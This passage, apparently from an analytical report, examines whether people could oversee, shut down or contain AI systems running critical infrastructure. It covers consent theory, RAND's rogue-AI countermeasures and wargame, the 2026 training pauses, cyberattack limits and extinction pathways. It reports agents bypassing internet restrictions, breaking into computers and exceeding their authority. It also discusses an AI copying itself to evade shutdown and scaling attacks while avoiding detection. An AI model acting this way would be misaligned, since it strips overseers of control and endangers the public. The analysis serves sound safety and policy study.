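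The Navy's preference for human judgement didn't prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, in the middle of a fight with Iranian ships, failed to take this in and reported a military aircraft that was descending. Patriot's operators made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. The incidents are too few and their circumstances too different to tell which service's approach saves more lives. But the comparison does support part of the reply, because the two services gave people very different roles with nearly the same technology.

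Design changes made after people have formed habits may achieve less. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The company added no training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. The US regulator opened another investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues say it is unclear how well the changes worked.

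Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. This practice costs money and is hardest to justify where the automation is most reliable. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. A utility that automates to employ fewer people won't welcome that advice, though a regulator could require the practice anyway.

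Organisations can also slow a process down. A company might have its AI submit tomorrow's pumping schedule by noon, so that an engineer has the afternoon to examine it. The delay does little harm because demand for water is fairly predictable. Delay would be much more dangerous in a missile defence unit, where a missile could hit while the crew waited to be sure.

### When an approver makes a difference

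Whether human oversight prevents a catastrophe depends largely on what happens if the approver does nothing. A nuclear launch under human control requires an order, so it does not happen if the officer hesitates. In automatic mode, the Patriot missile defense system fires unless someone halts it. A person can veto the launch, but if they are asleep, distracted or unsure, the system fires on the prior consent of whoever turned the automatic mode on.

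Approval is therefore a strong safeguard when decisions are rare, nothing happens without it, and the approver has time to check evidence that the AI can't alter. Opening a dam's floodgates could meet these conditions. The operator might open them a few times a year, could ask a colleague to look at the water level, and could usually wait ten minutes for an answer. The operator would also need enough practice to recognise a bad request, and managers who didn't punish every delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

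Human approval adds little protection when requests arrive by the hundred, almost all are harmless, and the only evidence comes from the system making the request. The night operator who signs off an AI's pumping decisions is in roughly this position. An AI that breaks in and sends commands directly would bypass the operator entirely. A float switch with no network connection that starts the pump whenever the water falls to a fixed level would protect the town better than the operator's approval.

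## Could people withdraw their consent by switching the systems off?

One objection is that society already consented when it installed the automation. Albuquerque's water authority chose to put its pump stations under computer control, and the city's residents have used the water ever since. The objection doesn't apply to an AI that breaks in, but it is much stronger where people have put an AI in charge and kept using the service for years, because they could presumably have ended the arrangement if they disliked it.

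### Consent and the cost of leaving

John Locke made a similar argument about governments in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Few people formally agree to obey their government, so Locke argued that they agree tacitly, by enjoying what it protects. Owning land counts as tacit consent, and so does lodging somewhere for a week or just travelling freely on the highway. But Locke also held that someone who has consented only tacitly can give up their land and join another country.

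The philosopher David Hume replied in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that most people can't realistically leave their country. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority just by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

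Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that hardly any government had ever rested on it. He thought people should usually obey anyway, because society couldn't survive without government. Someone could defend automation in the same way, by arguing that a city needs its pump controllers whether or not anyone agreed to them. But the city's need for them doesn't show that anyone consented.

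As Hume's example suggests, staying is evidence of agreement only if leaving was a reasonable option, so consent is weak if people can't withdraw it without serious harm. People who can't leave don't necessarily object. The man on the ship might like the captain, but we can't tell that from his staying aboard.

The result of this test depends on the person. A resident of Albuquerque can avoid the pump controllers only by moving away or drilling a well. The water authority's managers can replace a controller next year, though probably not tonight. The managers also chose to buy the system, unlike Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard asleep, but residents born later never had that choice.

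How disruptive it is to switch a system off also depends on the alternatives. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines lost money, but passengers could fly on other aircraft. Grounding every airliner in the world would have left them without that option.

### Butler, Kaczynski and the off switch

Samuel Butler applied this thought to machines in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country that destroyed its machines after a scholar warned that they would evolve to dominate humans. The scholar concedes that people would die out within six weeks if they lost all their tools and the knowledge of how to make more, so he proposes destroying only the machines that people can do without.

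In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a country gets rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years. People argue for years over that cutoff because they can't decide whether to keep a machine that washerwomen use to press laundry, and civil wars follow. Butler was joking, but he distinguishes giving up all machines, which would be fatal, from giving up some, which is possible but painful. His story also shows that people would have to agree on which ones to give up.

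In an earlier letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler wrote that if people could no longer destroy the machines, this would prove that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. In this report's sense of the word, people acquiesce only in what they could stop, so being unable to destroy the machines would prove nearly the opposite.

A darker version reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and read it before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning.

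Kaczynski thought people would eventually be unable to switch machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He expected this to happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for humans to make.

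The passage offers no evidence about how quickly this would happen or whether people would stop earlier. It also treats "the machines" as one thing with one switch, whereas a city can turn off an AI that schedules its buses and leave its pump controllers running. But a shutdown doesn't have to be suicidal for people to hesitate. Let

- p be the chance that an AI will cause a disaster if people leave it running,
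- L be the number of people the disaster would kill,
- e be the share of those deaths that a shutdown would prevent, and
- C be the number of people the shutdown itself would kill.

On average, the shutdown saves lives only if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the disaster would kill a million people and a shutdown would prevent half of those deaths. If the shutdown would kill 1,000 people, it is worth doing once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%. If it would kill 100,000, the chance has to exceed 20%. The more a society depends on the AI, the more evidence of danger it needs before switching the AI off, and that evidence may arrive too late. An official might wait even longer than this calculation would justify, because everyone would see the deaths from the shutdown and nobody could prove that the disaster would have happened.

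### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski's passage describes a drift without explaining what causes it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a mechanism. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. A company that mistreats its staff may face a strike, and a government that loses the support of its soldiers and taxpayers may not last.

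AI could remove the need for human workers. Companies would face the same competitive pressure as the investment firms in MIRI's essay, and governments might fall behind their rivals if they held back. As each organisation replaces its workers, those workers lose the influence they had from being needed. For example, a state that lives on taxes from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages. Some oil-rich states already have this problem because their revenue comes from oil.

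The losses can also reinforce each other. People with less economic power have less political influence, so they find it harder to pass laws that protect their economic position. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

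Striking, like switching a system off, is a way to withdraw consent. It works because the employer can't easily do without the strikers. If a port can run without dockers, they can still object to how it runs, but they can't stop it by striking.

Replacing workers can also make it harder to go back to relying on people. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a "capability debt" that organisations build up when they save money by cutting the junior jobs in which people learn to maintain complex systems. The resulting shortage of experienced staff appears years after the savings. The paper's evidence comes mainly from software development, so applying the idea to governments and essential services is more speculative.

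A serious criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues describe some people gaining power over others, not everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, first makes this argument about wealth. If AIs do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to the human owners of the companies and computers. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Most people might end up with little, but humans as a group would still have nearly all the wealth.

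In the notes, the critic makes a similar point about power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AIs were aligned, meaning they reliably did what these people intended, the AIs could warn them before they lost control. Such a small group could probably then agree to stop. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also expects a gradual problem to leave people time to respond once they understand it better.

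In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author responding to similar objections agreed with much of the criticism but could still imagine serious disempowerment without an AI takeover. The co-author expected AIs' current lack of legal rights to start to change first. If AIs could own property, the income from their work would no longer have to go to humans. Another participant doubted that AI advice would rescue people who didn't want to hear it, since an AI can respect someone's wish not to think about a problem and still leave them much worse off.

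The criticism is fairly convincing about who would end up with power, at least if developers solve alignment. Kulveit and colleagues need a more concrete account of how the heads of the largest AI companies would lose control of their own companies. But the criticism does little to show that most people could withdraw their consent. If a few dozen people can switch the systems off and everyone else has to accept their decision, most of the population is still in the position of Hume's passenger. Kaczynski also considered this possibility, and thought that if humans kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would control the large systems.

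Even a gradual problem may not leave enough time to respond, because acting on it can get harder each year while people may be coming to understand it better. By the time most people want to remove an AI from the tax office, the officials who knew how to do its work may have retired.

People who delegate a task may still be able to take it back. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, they need the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a town might not know how its AI schedules pumping but still control its water supply if it can dismiss the supplier and use another system by the end of the week.

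### Stopping an AI that has spread

Dismissing a supplier only works if the AI stays where the supplier put it. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that an AI could try to avoid a shutdown by copying itself to many other servers. If it succeeded, shutting down any one location would not stop it.

Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do at that point in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and that it might be able to survive without human maintainers. He examines three responses that could have worldwide reach and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

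The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or at least their power supply. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components.

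The pulse might not reach those computers at full strength. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

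The pulses could badly damage the power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight back. If the AI then restored itself from backups, the attack would have hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and launch their own nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent. It wouldn't destroy the AI, but it could stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating with each other. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

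- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes through smaller networks.
- **Disable the directory.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are based in the United States. If the servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
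- **Cut the connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points link networks to each other, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some of it.

The domain name system is the easiest of these for the United States to attack, but it exists mainly for human convenience, so an AI might lose less from its disappearance than people would. An unprepared shutdown could cause widespread harm because banks, traffic control, emergency services and some industrial control systems all use the internet. People would still have to find and remove every copy of the AI, and organise that work without the internet.

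Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. Programs he calls digital vermin would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Alternatively, a hunter/killer AI would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This would do less damage to infrastructure, and the defenders could run the hunter on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But the hunter would need to be capable enough to win and remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. If it escaped control, people would face two rogue AIs. He thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but nobody knows how to build such a program reliably.

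Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable. In the earlier formula, the nuclear option has a huge C and an unknown e, so it would make sense only if catastrophe were almost certain without it. Shutting down the internet has a smaller C, but its e may not be much larger.

This is good evidence that people shouldn't count on a global off switch, but weaker evidence that they couldn't stop a rogue AI, because Vermeer deliberately excluded many of the better options. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be preferable if people could identify specific targets. He also left out anything that needed long negotiations with other countries during the crisis, though he notes that planning with them beforehand could make more responses available. His analysis starts after the AI has spread, when the easiest opportunities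 to stop it have gone.

### Officials rehearse a shutdown

RAND also tested how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 participants played senior officials advising the US president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

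In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents were acting on their own, with no known motive. The agents had spread through systems around the world and were taking over factories.

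The participants wanted to switch things off in every run, but they didn't know what to switch off or how. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, and they weren't sure the government could carry out a large shutdown. Private companies, some of them abroad, own most of the equipment. The participants also wanted estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would cause (C in the formula). Some suggested building physical off switches into machines in case the attacker had taken over the software, though two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

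Not knowing who was responsible made the decision harder. If China had launched the attack, the participants thought the United States should prepare for a conflict with China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, but they found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

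By the second turn, the participants also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a way to contact China about a rogue AI. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and computer networks they would use to coordinate a response. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the option Vermeer found so unattractive.

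Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. Their opinion is very weak evidence of what would happen in reality, because RAND's staff had decided in advance how far the AI would spread, and the exercise didn't test whether the participants' plans would have succeeded. The participants also had no time to prepare, and a two-hour discussion is very different from a week of work by thousands of engineers. Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to explore an uncertain problem and find gaps in preparation, not as a forecast.

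It is better evidence of gaps in what officials know. If experienced officials don't know how to switch off a group of water systems or whom to call about it, it would be better for them to find out before a real crisis. This evidence is limited too, because engineers at the utilities may know things that national security officials don't, and the government may have plans that these participants hadn't seen.

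### The pauses of 2026

Stopping a system that hasn't spread is much easier. AISI, for example, ended its agents' runs within an hour of its security alert. Developers also paused some work on their most capable models in 2026, after agents broke into other organisations' computers.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

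OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as promising to pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

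These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with a great deal of money at stake, yet both voluntarily accepted delays, OpenAI more than once.

But they mostly stopped training, testing or future releases. Hospitals and other users don't yet rely on a model that is still in training or hasn't been released, so stopping it mostly affects the developer, which loses time and leaves computers idle. OpenAI's pause on the use of tools could in principle have affected people who relied on its models, but the press mainly treated it as a pause in training.

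Low dependence is one plausible reason the pauses were possible, since even a modest suspicion of danger can justify stopping when C is small. Other possible reasons are that the companies controlled the systems they paused, so they didn't need to persuade thousands of customers or a foreign government, and that the pauses were partial and some lasted only weeks. We can't tell how much low dependence contributed, because there is no comparable case of a developer finding similar faults in a model that essential services couldn't do without.

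The AWS outage of 2025 gives some idea of what switching off systems that people depend on would be like, even though Amazon was trying to restore service as fast as it could. A company would need a very good reason to cut off its customers on purpose.

Suppose a developer discovered that a model dispatching ambulances in fifty cities had begun to exceed its authority. The developer could probably stop the model within minutes. But unless the cities had kept another way to send ambulances, people would soon start dying, and the developer would have to weigh those deaths against a harm that might never happen. It might well decide to leave the model running while it looked for a fix.

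## How much harm do physical limits allow?

Even if people fail to stop an AI, it can do only what the equipment it controls can physically do. A pump can't move water faster than its motor allows, and a reservoir that holds two days' supply takes about two days to run dry after the pumps that fill it stop. To kill millions of people, a failure would have to overcome limits like these in a great many places or last until stored supplies run out.

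### From a bad command to a death

Suppose an AI takes over a waterworks and orders every pump to run at full power while the tank is full. The extra water leaves through an overflow pipe near the top of the tank. If the pressure in a pipe climbs too high, it pushes open a relief valve that a spring normally holds shut. If a motor draws too much current, a fuse melts. These devices contain no software and take no commands, so the AI would need someone at the site with tools to disable them.

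Fuses and other protective devices mainly protect equipment, and they often do so by stopping the service. If the fuses on all of a town's water pumps blow, no more water is pumped until somebody replaces the fuses. But replacing a fuse is much quicker than replacing a pump, so the town has a short outage instead of a long one. In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, for example, protective equipment disconnected power stations, and grid operators could start bringing them back that afternoon.

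Some protective equipment uses software. Electricity grids rely on protective relays, which detect a fault and open a breaker before the current damages a line or a transformer. Many modern relays are small computers that an attacker may be able to reach through a network. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes how hackers cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016 with malware that could in theory also disable one manufacturer's relays and cause lasting damage. The damage never happened because the hackers had made a mistake with the network addresses. A company that replaces a simple mechanical device with a programmable one usually gains precision but may lose a safeguard that no AI could have reached.

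Differences between sites also limit the damage. Two water companies may buy the same controller but connect it to different pumps, pipes and tanks, so a command that floods one site may do nothing at another. A program that erases hard disks, by contrast, works on almost any computer of the right type. A failure shared by many sites is therefore more likely to disable computers than to damage machinery. If a faulty update stopped the controllers at a hundred utilities, the pumps would probably still work, and crews who knew how could run them by hand.

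Stored supplies give those crews time. Hospitals keep fuel for their generators, and households have some food. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). But if no trucks or trains were running, grain in distant silos couldn't reach cities, and shortages could start long before the reserves ran out.

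Finally, people in different places get their water and power from different networks. An AI that shut down every pump in Albuquerque would leave Guelph's supply untouched. This separation protects humanity as a whole more than it protects the residents of any one city, because they share the same pipes and a failure lasting weeks could threaten all of them.

### Why cyberattacks have done less harm than expected

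Some analysts have warned since the 1990s that hackers could cripple a country as bombing can, but no cyberattack has come close. Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, explains this with what he calls the subversive trilemma. It concerns three properties of an attack:

- **Speed** is how quickly the attackers get from starting their preparations to causing an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
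- **Control** is how well the attackers command the systems they enter and the effects they cause.

An attacker who improves one of these usually loses some of the others, because hacking depends on secrecy. Hackers have to find flaws in a system somebody else designed and learn how it works without being noticed. If the victims notice, they can delete the malware and repair the flaw. Working faster leaves less time to learn, which leads to mistakes, and entering more systems gives more people a chance to notice. Careful attacks are therefore slow, and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop.

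Maschmeyer tests the theory on five operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
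| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to less than 1% of the population | Crews restored power by hand within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv around midnight | Crews restored power by hand within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries | Victims couldn't recover the data on their machines |
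| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets | Victims could reverse the damage |

The attackers spent a year longer on the 2016 grid attack than on the 2015 one and aimed to do more damage, but the outage was much shorter. NotPetya was fast and enormous in scale, but they lost control of it. It spread to Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, and the United States imposed sanctions. They then took twice as long to make BadRabbit, which was easier to control but had hardly any effect.

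NotPetya was by far the largest of the five. Maschmeyer puts its cost at about 0.5% of Ukraine's economic output for 2017. Greenberg reports in *Wired* a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, or roughly 1/8,000 of world output that year. That is enormous damage for a single piece of malware, but it is comparable to a bad recession in one country rather than to mass death.

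Five operations in one country can't establish a general law, and Maschmeyer has to judge intensity and control partly from indirect signs, such as whether the victims discovered an attack early. But he chose a case that should have favoured the attackers. Russian hackers knew the language, much of Ukraine's industrial equipment was Russian, and Sandworm had years to improve. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer ignores several important factors when he concludes that cyber operations are of limited use. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepts that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but argues that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

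Maschmeyer's trilemma is about how useful hacking is to a government, whose aims may differ from an AI's. He counts NotPetya's spread as a failure of control because it hurt Russian companies and led to sanctions. An AI that didn't care whom it hurt could accept that loss of control and attack as widely as possible. It would still have to get each machine to do something specific. NotPetya did the same simple thing to every computer it reached, but damaging a thousand different power stations would require knowledge of each one. For an attacker that wants only to cause harm, the trilemma therefore limits the damage at each place more than the number of places hit.

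### Which limits would a more capable AI loosen?

A capable AI would probably work much faster than Sandworm, the hackers behind the 2015 blackout. They needed about five months to get from the power companies' office computers towards the physical controls, and another 14 months to learn how to operate them. They spent much of that time studying, which an AI might do in days if it had the documents. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some of the delay in American cyber operations isn't technical, but comes from an organisation that US Cyber Command inherited from an intelligence agency, where patience mattered more than speed. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have that source of delay.

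In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated rules on classified information, and to gather enough experts for a large attack. An independent AI wouldn't have to follow the secrecy rules, and it could supply its own experts by running more copies of itself.

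AI would perhaps ease the shortage of experts more than any other limit. Suppose that preparing to do lasting damage at one plant takes ten years of expert work. Preparing for a thousand plants would then take 10,000 years of work, or five years for 2,000 experts. An AI running 100,000 copies, each as good as an expert, could finish in about five weeks if the copies could get the information they needed.

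Predicting an attack's effects is harder to speed up, because old plants contain equipment that nobody has fully documented, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that an engineer rewired years ago. An AI could practise on a simulation, but the simulation would leave out whatever the AI didn't know. The AI might well have avoided the address mistake that spoiled the 2016 attack, because the correct format was a fact about the software. But it couldn't read about the sticking valve anywhere, and might learn of it only when the attack failed.

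A larger attack would also be easier to discover. If an AI prepared attacks on 1,000 utilities, and each had an independent 1% chance of noticing beforehand, the chance that none noticed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of staying hidden from all of them, the AI would have to reduce each utility's chance of noticing to about 0.07%. But a utility that notices may not act. According to Maschmeyer, all the companies that lost power in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and none acted on it or reported it. One utility's discovery would stop the attacks on the others only if somebody passed on the warning and the other utilities took it seriously.

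It is disputed whether AI makes attacks more or less likely to be discovered. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects it to help defenders more than attackers, because AI is good at detection but poor at deception. The evidence from incidents in 2026 is mixed. AISI's security team caught AISI's own agents, and a software maintainer refused the code that one of them was pushing, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Even if Maschmeyer is right about AI in general, a small waterworks won't benefit unless it installs defensive AI.

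Some physical limits would hold however capable the AI became. It couldn't remotely operate a breaker that a crew had disconnected from the network, empty a reservoir faster than the pipes allow, or send a command to a spring-loaded valve. To get around these limits, it would need a person or a robot at every site.

Physical safeguards deserve attention even from people who are very worried about AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that fully autonomous cyber weapons are a credible path to catastrophe, and that governments will inevitably develop them. Its proposed remedies include "analogue resilience", which relies on equipment and procedures that work without computers. A utility can often add these safeguards without knowing which AI might attack it or how.

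### A world without electricity

The limits discussed so far mostly concern an attack's initial damage. Far more people could die if essential services stayed down for a year. No outage that long has happened on a large scale, so the evidence comes from models.

Moersdorf and colleagues model what would happen to harvests if the world lost its electrical grids and the industry that depends on them. They list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, a globally coordinated cyberattack, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stayed at home. They look at corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories in the human diet.

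They begin with a map that divides the world's farmland into small cells, and fit a statistical model to the yields in each cell around 2010. The model has the form

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where μ is the expected yield and each x is something that affects it, such as nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate or soil. The β values measure how strongly each factor matters. Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 20% and losing machinery cut it by another 20%, for example, 64% of the original yield would remain (0.8 × 0.8). After fitting the model, the researchers reduce the inputs to what farmers might still have and calculate the new yields.

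In the first year, farmers have enough stored fuel to run their machines. Before the disaster, farming used the equivalent of about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and the world's above-ground diesel stocks are about 147 million, though other users would want some of it. Electric irrigation pumps stop at once, and fertiliser falls to roughly a tenth of its normal level because factories no longer make it. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is also less manure. From the second year, the fuel, artificial fertiliser and pesticides have run out. Cattle pull the ploughs and provide the only manure.

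| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields fall most in regions with the most industrial farming. In the second phase, they fall by almost half in North America but by only about a quarter in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs. In parts of central Europe, they fall by as much as 75%.

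The true losses could be larger. The model leaves out seeds, and many farmers in rich countries buy new seed every year from large companies that could no longer produce it. It also leaves out how quickly farmers could learn to work with animals. Moersdorf and colleagues expect most of the missing factors to make the losses worse, and an earlier estimate put the fall at 60%. The model also oddly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. But people adapt in ways that a model based on past yields can't capture. A commentator in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* points out that farm households respond to economic incentives, and the price of food would give them a very strong one.

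Moersdorf and colleagues don't estimate deaths. A harvest half the usual size wouldn't necessarily kill half the population, because farm animals eat much of the world's corn and soybeans, and people could eat those crops instead if somebody could get the food to them. They assume in their model that some transport keeps running, so a complete breakdown of transport would be worse than anything it covers. A famine that killed one person in a thousand would kill about eight million people, so a worldwide loss of this kind seems very likely to be a catastrophe.

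The model starts with the grids already down everywhere, so it doesn't show that an AI could cause such a loss. Even the first-year figures apply only if crews fail to restore power for months. Opening breakers, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015, wouldn't keep the power off into a second year, so an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment or keep repair crews from using it. Moersdorf and colleagues note that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. An AI that could destroy thousands of them at once would be far more dangerous than one that could only switch them off. The 2016 attack on Kyiv is evidence that hackers have at least tried to cause lasting damage of this kind.

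A much worse estimate comes from a July 2008 hearing of the US House Armed Services Committee. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel in which 90% of Americans die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse attack. William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up to study such attacks, replied that this was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population at the time, as a basically rural economy.

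Graham based his reply on a quick comparison with the past, not on a model of who would die and when. Americans in an earlier rural economy didn't have modern crop varieties, stored diesel or other countries that could send food. The crop model predicts that North American yields would fall by about 48%, which is far too small a drop to imply 90% deaths. But without electricity, people would also lack treated water, medicines and any easy way to move food into cities.

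The length of the blackout is also in dispute. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation for the electricity industry, concluded that such a pulse could black out several states but probably would not black out the whole country for months or years. If the institute is right, the undamaged states could help with repairs, as western New York did in 2003. The 90% figure is therefore best treated as one official's guess about an extreme case. Even if that figure were ten times too high, a blackout of that length would kill about 30 million people in the United States.

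### Could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published a study on whether an AI could cause human extinction, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, who also examined the options for a global off switch, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded any collapse of society that left survivors. They then studied three ways an AI might try to cause extinction.

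**Nuclear weapons** would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer's team considered what would happen if an AI could launch them all. The explosions couldn't reach everyone. They would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. It would be an immense catastrophe, but some people would survive. In The Debrief, Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees about today's weapons but adds that a determined country could plausibly build an arsenal capable of causing extinction.

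The team worried more about **pathogens**. It judged that an engineered pandemic could plausibly come close to killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger, because the AI would have to find a way to reach them. The report seems to have been more cautious than the article. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither settle the question nor rule the scenario out in the report.

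**Geoengineering**, here meaning deliberately overheating the planet, is also possible in principle. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move to cooler regions, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange production on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing or anyone stopping it.

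The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve but not impossible, so the findings don't fully support the hypothesis. It also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
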